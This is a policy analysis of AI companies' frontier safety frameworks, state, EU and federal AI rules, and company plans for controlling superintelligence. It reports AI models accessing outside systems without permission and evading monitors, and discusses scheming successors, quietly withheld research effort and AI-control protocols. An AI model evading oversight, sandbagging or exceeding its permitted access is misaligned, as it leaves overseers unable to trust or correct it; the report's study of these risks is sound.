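Under the June framework, xAI will develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable". This condition is broader than Google's safeguard rules because it applies to development as well as release. But xAI refers to thresholds and risk tiers without giving any, and no longer names the benchmarks it uses, so the framework provides no way to predict when xAI would stop. It also has no specific rules for releasing weights.

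xAI became less specific just as it acknowledged a greater danger. In December, xAI reported that its models were worse at hacking than a human professional, and relied on training them to refuse dangerous requests. Six months later it wrote that frontier models could already give meaningful help with developing and carrying out cyberattacks. It added content filters and monitoring, but no limit on how capable a model may be or how often its safeguards may fail.

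Some evidence suggests that xAI has not followed even its own, looser frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing the results. Grok 4 also exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published the following month, omitted them.

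| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control |
| Who decides | An unnamed "governance function" | The Chief AI Officer, with the Director of Alignment and Risk | No named person or body |
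| What happens at the highest level | Google needs a safety case for release and risky internal use, but may continue development if it judges its security adequate | Meta continues development only with safeguards that it has tested | The framework defines no levels, and xAI proceeds if it finds the risk acceptable |
| Competitor clause | Rivals' weaker protections can justify weaker ones at Google | No explicit clause | No explicit clause |
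| Outside review | Optional | Optional | No commitment |
| How the text can change | Google reviews it at least once a year, and internal bodies review the new version | Meta reviews it at least once a year, the two officers confirm changes, and Meta publishes its reasons | xAI reviews it "periodically" and describes no approval process |

### Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese developers

Microsoft and Amazon are more specific than Google about some ordinary corporate controls. In the texts examined by *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Microsoft makes designated senior executives responsible for managing risks, subjects its framework to internal audit, and retests models at least every six months. Amazon devotes almost three pages to security, names its encryption standards, and uses mathematical methods to verify some of its protections. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance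 Framework* (2026) is a newer version, and the company expects to revise it significantly over time.

The leading Chinese developers have not published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found none at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Only Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments. All three work under Chinese regulation, and the institute attributes much of their safety rating to it and little to their own initiative. It describes leaving everything to the government as "complete passivity" about the most extreme risks. If one of these companies came close to automating AI research without a published framework, Anthropic would struggle to find strong evidence that every competitor had adequate protections, so it probably would not have to delay.

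### How independent studies score the frameworks

The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the nonprofit SaferAI. Its researchers scored twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results.

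| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since other dangerous industries have had decades to develop their practices, but some gaps are still hard to excuse. Nine companies scored zero on committing to look for unidentified kinds of risk. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

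On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored highest. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promises annual external audits of whether it follows its framework, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. Such promises may be easier to make for a company whose models are less capable. G42 ranked third overall, but the study discloses that SaferAI helped write its framework, so that ranking deserves some caution.

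Every leading company except OpenAI has since replaced the framework that was scored. Meta, for instance, scored only 15% on governance but has since named the officers who make decisions and promised a protected way for staff to report violations. The study also measured only whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is well designed or the company keeps it, which helps explain why Meta came out slightly ahead of Google. AI Lab Watch, which also considered the companies' wider safety practices, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

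The Future of Life Institute used a different method. It collected evidence on nine companies, and a panel of seven experts gave them letter grades in six areas, with members grading the areas they knew best. The experts decided for themselves how to weigh the evidence. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had no framework, each received a D-, only slightly below xAI. The panel graded xAI before the company dropped its numerical limits.

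Both studies rank Anthropic and OpenAI first and second, but the studies are not fully independent. The institute took its criteria for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, though its own panel chose the grades. The institute also had to assume that the companies' official reports were true. Neither study can therefore show how well the companies follow their frameworks.

The institute also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. That is clearly true of Anthropic but only partly true of Meta, because Meta still makes further development of a Critical model conditional on safeguards that work, and its new thresholds apply to more models than the old ones did.

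## What laws and the White House accord add to voluntary promises

US consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers, and securities law forbids them to mislead investors. A company that published a safety framework and secretly ignored it could therefore be breaking the law. These laws don't prevent a company from openly weakening its framework at any time, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

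A legislature can set one safety standard for the whole industry, or it can let each company write its own and punish those that depart from it. California chose the second approach, which gives a company's own framework nearly the force of law.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. In an analysis of the bill, legislative staff called it "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 does not include SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

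The law covers anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. It concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

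A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But the law itself does not set thresholds or require any particular safeguard.

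The company must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. Under section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, it may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

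SB 53 has force because it requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. If a company's framework says it will release a model only if the model refuses at least 80% of dangerous biology questions, the company breaks the law by releasing one that refuses 60%. The state would have much more trouble proving a violation if the framework said only that the risk must be "acceptable", as xAI's voluntary framework does.

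The law therefore gives companies a reason to be vague. xAI dropped its numerical limits six months after SB 53 took effect. The timing does not show that the law caused the change, but a company that feared fines would have had a reason to make it.

A company must review its framework at least once a year. It may change the framework at any time without anyone's approval, so it can weaken a promise and then comply with the weaker version. If a change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Anthropic's voluntary policy is slightly stricter about timing, because it requires the company to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect.

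Under SB 53, only the state's attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, one penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A lawsuit could hurt a company more by exposing its internal documents. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers, and it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

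Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the definition is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but not if it happens in a test designed to elicit it. It is therefore doubtful that developers would have to report an incident like OpenAI's at Hugging Face, which began in a hacking test.

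### What New York, Illinois and the European Union add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that they must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers removed that ban in later amendments.

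Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits address a practical weakness in California's SB 53, under which the attorney general can punish a violation only after finding out about it. But the audits do not begin until 2028, and AI will probably have surpassed the best human AI researchers by then if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right.

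The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties, but signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, so it must satisfy the Act another way.

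The code requires more than SB 53. A signatory must define measurable risk tiers and decide in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. It must give regulators a detailed report on each covered model by the time the model goes on the market, and must usually bring in independent evaluators. It must make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if no one was hurt.

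The penalties are also much larger. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

SB 53 requires a company to have a framework and follow it, but this doesn't have to be the safety policy the company is known for. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same title as Microsoft's policy. OpenAI designates this document, rather than its Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. The document also serves as the public summary of the framework OpenAI must have under the EU code.

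| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own safety policy | Compliance with SB 53 and the EU code |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Main risk areas | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
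| Consequence of the highest level | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified Critical-level protections | OpenAI does not deploy the model while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels |
| Competitor clause | OpenAI may lower its requirements under certain conditions | No explicit clause |

OpenAI's compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, and it includes manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework. But it leaves out the promise to halt. Its highest cybersecurity tier is defined in nearly the same words as the Critical level that Astra reached, yet OpenAI promises only to hold back deployment until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

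California therefore has no clear way to fine OpenAI for breaking its promise to halt. The attorney general could try two indirect arguments. The first is that OpenAI violated its compliance document, where it writes that it may approve a model for "continued development" when the remaining risk is acceptable, which suggests that it should not do so otherwise. The second is that the promise was a misleading statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk, but this would require showing more than that OpenAI had broken its word.

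OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework can go beyond the law and change as the science develops. This has some merit, since a company that could be fined for its most ambitious promises might make fewer of them. Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework for SB 53, in December 2025. But under this arrangement, a court would not necessarily enforce the best-known promises.

OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control comes close to describing superintelligence. A model in this tier outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects, works independently for long periods, and can evade human control without monitors reliably detecting it. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. It specifies no safeguards for this one, but its general rule about acceptable risk would apply. A company can therefore describe something very like superintelligence in a legal document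 without publishing a plan for it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that several of these companies had recently disclosed incidents in which their models accessed outside systems without permission.

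Trump posted the accord on his Truth Social account as one page of text and a page of signatures. The text has the heading "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
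2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The third layer is a new promise for Google, Meta and xAI, whose own frameworks do not require outside review. The fourth layer adds less for OpenAI because it already had a board safety committee.

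The accord says little about what its measures should achieve. It sets no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous and does not say what a company must do if it cannot fix a problem. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) points out that the accord mentions no penalties, and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. An audit under these terms might help a board that wants to know the truth, but the public could not tell whether the audit had taken place.

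Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means voluntary. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but set no date. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei, who has proposed legislation himself, called the accord only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

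Despite its name, the accord neither defines superintelligence in its published text nor asks for a plan to control it. The name comes from an executive order Trump signed the same day, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, the new term takes over the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, such as a program that recommends films.

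The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Until Congress changes the law, an official commitment about "super intelligence" covers AI in general.

### How Washington can hold back a model

The federal government had more control over frontier models in 2026 than the accord suggests. The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI on 1 June, according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). The order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly stated that it created no licensing requirement.

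Eleven days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. If the government can force one company to withdraw its best products within days, other companies have good reason to treat a request as an order.

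This power is real, but its use is hard to predict. The White House met the leading AI companies in early August to clear up confusion about its rules, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the rules stayed private and that smaller developers were unhappy. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. The public cannot check whether officials apply the same standard to every company or look for misalignment at all. In October, Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the director of national intelligence would lead a new group on AI, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members.

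The government used this power when models were ready for customers or already in use. That leaves a large gap if the main danger comes from AI that a company uses internally to do AI research.

### The bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would give federal control a stronger legal basis. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by 4 December 2026.

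Under Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a regulator could step in against a dangerous model, but developers would have no binding federal safety standards to meet beforehand. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Currently, a company can usually release a model unless somebody stops it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go further by placing government evaluators inside the companies and making developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. A company whose agents broke into another firm's systems could have to pay for the damage even if nobody had told the agents to do it. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January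 2027, they would not apply until about July 2028.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence outright. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they also envision a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban would need a much narrower definition than the one in Trump's order, which covers ordinary software.

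### Whether any rule requires a plan or can stop a training run

No American or European rule in force in December 2026 requires a company to publish a superintelligence plan. SB 53 requires parts of one, since a large developer must describe how it handles models that might get around oversight. But the developer can cover only its current models, without mentioning systems that outperform its own staff. Signatories to the EU code are also asked to estimate when they will have models that exceed the highest risk tier they have reached so far. A company can make that forecast without knowing how to make such a model safe.

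The rules do slightly more about training. Under the EU code, a signatory promises to continue developing a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise to reduce them before proceeding. This is the nearest thing in force to a duty to stop a training run, and it applies regardless of what competitors do. But the company writes the criteria for acceptable risk and makes the first judgement about whether they are met.

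The European Commission can challenge that judgement. If it has serious and well-founded concerns about systemic risk, the AI Act allows it to demand stronger safeguards, restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. Losing the European market would be expensive, but a company could accept the loss and keep training in the United States.

California can fine a company that continues a training run in breach of its own SB 53 framework, but the law does not let the attorney general halt the run. The federal government's actions in June 2026 concerned finished models, and the White House accord gives nobody outside a company the authority to stop anything. The developer therefore still decides whether to stop a run, unless a government finds a broader emergency power it is willing to use.

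## What companies have published about controlling superintelligent systems

No leading developer has published a complete superintelligence plan. Several have published parts of one, such as research agendas, safety goals with deadlines, and statements about when they would slow down. They wrote these for different purposes, so comparing the documents requires a common standard.

### What a plan would have to answer

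Marius Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025), he imagines a company that expects to have AI able to replace its best researchers by 2027 and will accept a delay of at most three months. He sets two minimum conditions for avoiding catastrophe. The company must have at least SL4 security by the time such AI exists, because safeguards do little if a thief or the model itself can run a copy without them. And the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be successfully scheming, that is, hiding its own aims while appearing to cooperate.

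Hobbhahn also wants a plan to state its assumptions, how much the company will spend on safety and how much risk it will accept. He wants leaders to agree beforehand on what evidence would make them pause, and then to look for it. He thinks companies should publish all this, apart from genuine secrets, so outsiders can find mistakes. He considers his own list far from sufficient and compares it to asking whether a car could at least have brakes.

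The Future of Life Institute looks for many of the same things when it grades companies. It also asks how a company would stop insiders from using superintelligence to seize power, and how it would spread the benefits if AI caused mass unemployment. Those are important questions, but a company could answer them well and still have no way to control its system. For control, a plan has to answer five questions:

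1. How would the company make a system safe if the system outperformed the company's own staff?
2. How would it check that this had worked, when its testers might be unable to judge the system's answers?
3. What result would make it stop training or using the system?
4. What would it do if the method failed?
5. Who outside the company could examine the evidence?

If nobody can yet answer the first two questions, companies have good reason not to fix technical details years ahead, because they might commit to the wrong method. They can still give the other three answers, which don't depend on a scientific breakthrough. A company could admit that its method was unfinished and say what it would do if the method was still unfinished when the system was ready to train.

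### OpenAI from Superalignment to the automated researcher

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* argued that superintelligence would need special treatment. It suggested two measures that depended on others acting: governments could set up a joint project, or developers could agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grew each year.

Two months later OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up that system's work. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn, OpenAI repeated that it planned to give the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by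 June 2023.

The project had a method, a budget and a four-year deadline, but OpenAI did not say what it would do if it had no solution by July 2027. In May 2024, ten months after OpenAI announced the team, both leaders resigned and the company dissolved it.

OpenAI's public statements then put more weight on society's ability to cope. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* compared what AI needs with the growth of cybersecurity, where software, standards, monitoring and emergency teams reduced the danger to a tolerable level. The comparison works well for misuse, where defenders can learn from many small attacks, but less well for a superintelligent system that escapes control, since the first failure might leave nobody able to learn from it.

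Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reported that OpenAI opposed deploying any superintelligent system without robust ways to align and control it. That principle does not clearly cover training such a system or using it inside the company to do research.

By September 2026 OpenAI was much closer to relying on AI researchers. According to Fortune (2026), it said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It was still aiming to have, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

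OpenAI's chief global affairs officer set out the accompanying safety position on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane wrote that OpenAI should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI wants supervised AI systems to do research that advances both capabilities and alignment, with each generation helping to make the next safer. This is close to the 2023 method, but Lehane gives no deadline and reserves no share of computing power for alignment.

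OpenAI's position depends heavily on the difference between supervised and fully autonomous research, but Lehane does not say where the line is. With three agent-days of work for each human day, a person can still follow a good part of the work. At a hundred to one, supervision would mean reading a small sample or trusting other AI systems to read the rest. OpenAI could move gradually from the first situation to the second without its stated position ever requiring it to stop.

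However, Lehane writes that OpenAI will slow or stop developing or deploying systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, and that safety should take priority if there is a conflict. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in an essay three days earlier. He thinks developers may need to slow down when they can no longer confidently show that their systems are safe, and worries that "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026).

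OpenAI's partial pause in August gives these statements some credibility, but neither defines how much confidence is enough. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Pachocki writes that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI, though he adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Without a stated limit, the company has to decide each time whether the need for defence outweighs the risk, and that need will seem strongest when AI in general is most dangerous.

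### Using AI to align stronger AI

Hobbhahn's proposal uses the same basic method as OpenAI's. People could align a system about as capable as themselves, which they can still test, and have it help align a slightly stronger one, which would then help align the next. They may then not have to supervise a superintelligent system directly, which they may never be able to do.

The best argument for using AI to do safety research is that it could produce an enormous amount of it quickly. In Hobbhahn's scenario, AI compresses a hundred years of human safety research into less than one. If AI is speeding up the rest of AI research anyway, safety researchers who don't use it will fall further behind with each generation of models. Checking an idea is also often easier than having it. A researcher who could never have devised an experiment may still be able to repeat it and check the result.

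The main objection to using a model to align its successor is that the model might be untrustworthy. A scheming model could propose a training method that looked sound but gave its successor the same hidden aims. The successor would be better at hiding them, and would then be asked to align the next model. This is why one of Hobbhahn's two minimum conditions is that the first powerful AI research assistant isn't scheming.

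An honest helper could also fail. Developers often reward models for work that people approve of, so a model may learn to write research that convinces its reviewers whether or not it is right. In some fields, such mistakes soon become obvious, as when a badly designed chip doesn't work. But until a far more capable system exists, nobody can fully test whether a method will keep it honest.

Defenders of the method reply that people can get useful work from a helper they do not trust. Researchers at Redwood Research have developed AI control, which assumes that the model is scheming and looks for ways to work with it while limiting the harm. One team designs the protections and another plays the hostile model. Hobbhahn would rely mainly on monitoring models' written reasoning as long as it stayed readable and accurate, with control as a backup. If the reasoning became unreadable or misleading,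 he would use control as the main defence. He thinks readable reasoning is worth up to twice the normal running cost in ordinary uses and up to five times in high-stakes ones.

Astra's ability to evade OpenAI's monitors counts against relying on monitoring. Control does not depend on the model reasoning honestly, but it is better at preventing harmful actions than at detecting poor research. A model that quietly withholds its best ideas may never do anything that control measures could block.

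The reply justifies using AI on safety problems whose answers people can check, such as finding weaknesses in a monitoring system, but not relying on successive generations of AI all the way to superintelligence. For that, a company would need to say what it must establish about one generation before letting it help build the next. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction by requiring Astra to pass alignment tests before wider internal use, though those tests still depend on people being able to interpret the results.

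The method also works only if the company puts the AI to work on safety, which Hobbhahn lists as an assumption about the people in charge. A company under commercial pressure could use the same automated researchers to build the next model faster, and OpenAI's current aim of advancing both capabilities and alignment would allow almost any split between the two.

### Anthropic's research agenda and its Roadmap

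Anthropic's broadest statement on the problem, *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard alignment turns out to be. In the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic saw its role as gathering evidence that the problem could not be solved and warning others. This partly answers what the company would do if its methods failed, but *Core Views* does not say what evidence would show that the pessimistic scenario was true.

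Anthropic's staff later published some of the technical detail. According to the Future of Life Institute, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in 2025 that he hoped interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could reliably detect most problems by 2027. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, published a checklist in September 2024 of what a developer would need to achieve for broadly superhuman AI to go well. He presented it as his own best guess. In 2025 he proposed relying on continuous testing and overlapping safety mechanisms, so that one mechanism could catch problems another missed.

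Unlike these essays, the Frontier Safety Roadmap has deadlines. Anthropic also keeps a record of what happened to each goal. The table combines that record with the older goals listed in Anthropic's *Previous goals*.

| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, with no new goal to follow it |
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Recorded as complete on 2 April |
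| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as complete on 8 July |
| Plan and cost a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Built and running on live systems |
| Check that training and behaviour follow Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired |
| Find jailbreaks as well as outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |
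| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Keep and analyse records of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Make a wide range of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Anthropic has a good record on the goals it could define precisely. Its automated system for finding jailbreaks matched or beat the best human attempts in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two rather than the weeks or months people had needed. Its prototype for verifying outputs would help against an attacker who secretly altered or replaced a model, and has already exposed one harmless fault.

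Anthropic retired the goal that mattered most for superintelligence. Claude's Constitution describes the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have. Anthropic had planned to review a sample of its training data for conflicts with the document, assess its models' behaviour, and test its own assessment methods thoroughly, probably on models it had deliberately made misaligned. It did much of this, but it tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended, and it stopped the routine data review because the review had found nothing that existing checks had missed.

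Dropping a redundant check is reasonable, but the review looked for serious conflicts "in ways that Claude itself can detect", so a clean result is reassuring only if Claude can recognise such conflicts and will report them. Tests on deliberately misaligned models are one of the few ways to find out whether the assessment methods would detect a real problem, and Anthropic fell short of its plan for these tests.

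Anthropic has not set a new alignment goal with a target date while it considers which goals would be most effective. Yet it thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027. The Roadmap still says Anthropic expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits consistently by then.

Anthropic's security work raises a similar timing problem. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one or two years, and acknowledged that powerful AI might arrive in that time. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had prioritised other work over the matching physical security. This is progress, but Hobbhahn's condition requires SL4 security to be in place before AI can replace top researchers.

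The Roadmap does not require Anthropic to slow down if it misses a goal. Mowshowitz can accept that a company does not yet know all its red lines, but thinks it is a bad sign if the company cannot name any. Anthropic plans to publish a policy proposal on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, or explain why it has not.

### Google DeepMind's paper and where it stops

Google DeepMind's safety researchers published the most systematic of these technical documents, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, in April 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the paper divides the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks that no single actor causes, and concentrates on the first two.

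The paper proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train an aligned model, then add security measures meant to limit the damage if the training has failed. Before deployment, they would compile the evidence in a safety case. There they could argue either that the model is unable to cause severe harm or that the safeguards would catch any attempt.

This answers more of the five questions than most company documents do, because it includes a plan in case its main method fails. But the AGI it covers performs at about the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The top 1% would still outperform it, whereas a superintelligence would clearly outperform them too. The argument from inability doesn't work for superintelligence, and the argument from safeguards becomes much harder to make when the system may understand the safeguards better than the people who built them.

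Google's interpretability researchers have also lowered their ambitions. In December 2025 they announced that they would shift from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to developing methods that give useful, if incomplete, answers on practical tasks. This may well produce better tools sooner, but it makes it less likely that anyone will soon be able to inspect a finished model and determine its goals. That would have been the most direct way to check a system that outperforms its testers.

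Over the same period, Google has weakened its commitment to pause. In the first version of its safety framework, the company said it would pause development or deployment if a model reached a threshold before the protections were ready. In the second, it said its response might include a pause. The institute found no such commitment in versions 3.0 and 3.1.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
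|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Supervised AI researchers help align each new generation | Several lines of alignment research, with overlapping tests | Safer training and security around the model |
| Checking a system that outperforms its testers | Monitoring and alignment tests designed for current models | Alignment assessments and interpretability, with no dated goal | Safety cases for systems up to the 99th percentile |
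| When to stop | When the risk is "unacceptable", or at the Critical level until it has specified protections | In two scenarios that depend on competitors | No current commitment to pause |
| If the method fails | Slow or stop, and make society more resilient | Warn the world that alignment may not be solvable | Rely on the second line of defence |
| Outside checks | Supports mandatory independent assessment | Has committed to giving independent evaluators deeper access within the company | Optional |

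### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Meta has said more about why it wants superintelligence than about how it would control it. In a July 2025 post, *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would need to be rigorous about the risks and careful about which models it released openly. A year earlier, he had instead argued that open models were inherently safer because more people could examine them.

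Meta's safety framework now mentions several dangers that a plan would have to address, including models that copy themselves, acquire resources or gradually weaken people's ability to oversee them, but it makes no binding promise to test for these. Meta has also promised to publish a description of how each frontier model should behave and to report how well the model complies. The description is to include that the model should accept being shut down and should not seek power through coercion. This would give outsiders a standard for judging current models, though a more capable model might comply only when it knew it was being tested.

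Microsoft announced a programme for "humanist" superintelligence in November 2025, as Outlook Business reported. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, described systems that would stay within limits and serve people, unlike AI with unlimited autonomy. A narrower system might well be easier to control, so the choice of goal contributes to safety. But it leaves open how Microsoft would keep a very capable system within those limits.

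The Future of Life Institute found no strategy from xAI and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI did promise in its August 2025 framework to shut a system down fully until the company had found a more targeted response. That might help in an emergency if the system still obeyed its operators, but a plan for superintelligence cannot assume that it would.

### What the AI Safety Index measured

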